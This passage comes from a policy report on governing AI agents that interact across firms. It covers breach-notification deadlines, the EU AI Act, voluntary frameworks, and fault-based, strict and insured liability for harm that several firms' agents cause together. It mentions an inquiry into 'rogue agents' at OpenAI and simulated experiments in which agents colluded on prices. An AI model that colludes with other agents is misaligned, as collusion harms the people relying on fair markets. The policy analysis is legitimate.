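A notification deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI had recorded the incident within about 54 days, but it took at least 29 more to send the email, and the portal went offline five days after that. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery could have removed most of the 29 days. To shorten the first period, the law would have to require developers to look for such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon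 agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

Even a binding duty may not produce prompt notice. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how Services Australia handled its own data breaches under the existing scheme. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the agency reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. A deadline therefore needs someone to enforce it, and the recipient needs an urgent contact point that staff monitor at all hours.

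### What public rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding instrument, but its most relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must design them to keep logs automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent staff to oversee them and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents to a regulator, generally within 15 days.

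An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products such as lifts. An agent that buys bearings would probably not count as high-risk.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that firms limit an agent's possible harm before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users. The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand issued joint security guidance the same year, advising organisations to adopt agents cautiously and restrict their privileges. Both documents are voluntary, as are NIST's identity tenets.

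| Instrument | Does it bind firms? | Does it address agents of different organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Indirectly, by giving separate duties to providers and users |
| Singapore's framework | No | Partly, through advice on sharing responsibility with outside suppliers |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Partly, as a security risk from connected systems |
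| NIST's tenets | No | Partly, since a traceable identity helps a counterparty |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Only where a country enacts it | Yes, for contracts |

Most of these instruments therefore address how a firm manages its own agent. The AI Act's logging duty, for example, would not require the manufacturer and supplier to use a common transaction number. Voluntary guidance can still gain legal weight if a contract incorporates it or a court uses it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. No published study measures whether any of these instruments has reduced harm between organisations.

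### Who should pay when several firms contributed

Suppose the three firms' agents each stay within their limits but together delay a batch of pumps, and a hospital that ordered them has to cancel operations. Under fault-based liability, the hospital can recover damages from a firm only by showing that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm whose agent caused the harm must pay damages even if it took reasonable care.

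Strict liability is most attractive when the victim is an outsider. The hospital can't inspect the agents' logs, much as Services Australia could not inspect OpenAI's, so proving carelessness might be impossible. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to consider whether to use an agent for a task at all, because they pay for accidents even when they took every reasonable precaution.

Its weakness appears when several firms share the bill. Suppose each firm could run a yearly check that costs $3,000 and reduces the expected harm by $6,000. The checks are clearly worthwhile. But if n firms split the loss equally, a check that costs c and reduces the harm by r pays for the firm only when

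c < r/n

With three firms, each would spend $3,000 on the check to save only $2,000, so none runs it. Dividing the loss according to each firm's contribution to it would help, but the best automated methods identify the wrong agent in about three out of ten failures.

Fault-based liability can solve this problem. If reasonable care includes the check and the other two firms have done it, a firm that skips it risks paying for the whole loss, so spending $3,000 on the check is cheaper. This is the best argument for judging firms by fault when they work together and can inspect one another's records. But somebody has to define reasonable care for a new technology, and if all three firms meet that standard, the hospital receives no compensation.

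Insurance can pay a victim even when the responsible firm is bankrupt, if the policy covers the harm. An insurer that handles claims from many firms can also learn which controls prevent losses and charge less to firms that use them. The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes insurance, along with liability rules and procurement standards, to encourage responsible behaviour. However, an insured firm has less reason to be careful unless its premium reflects its conduct. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies.

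For the bearing marketplace, a combination looks better than any one of these. The members could judge fault among themselves under the participation agreement, using its shared logs and tests. The law could make one party, such as the firm that sold the pumps, strictly liable to outsiders, require it to carry insurance, and let it recover from the others afterwards. International nuclear law similarly places liability on the plant's operator and requires financial cover. The hospital would not have to work out which agent failed, but the arrangement is harder to apply on the open internet, where the victim may not be able to identify any of the firms.

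No direct evidence yet shows how any of these rules affects accidents involving agents. Expected damages lowered prices in the simulated markets, which suggests that agents can respond to financial consequences, but those experiments concerned collusion. Studies conflict on whether no-fault car insurance in the United States, which limits drivers' right to sue, increased fatal accidents.
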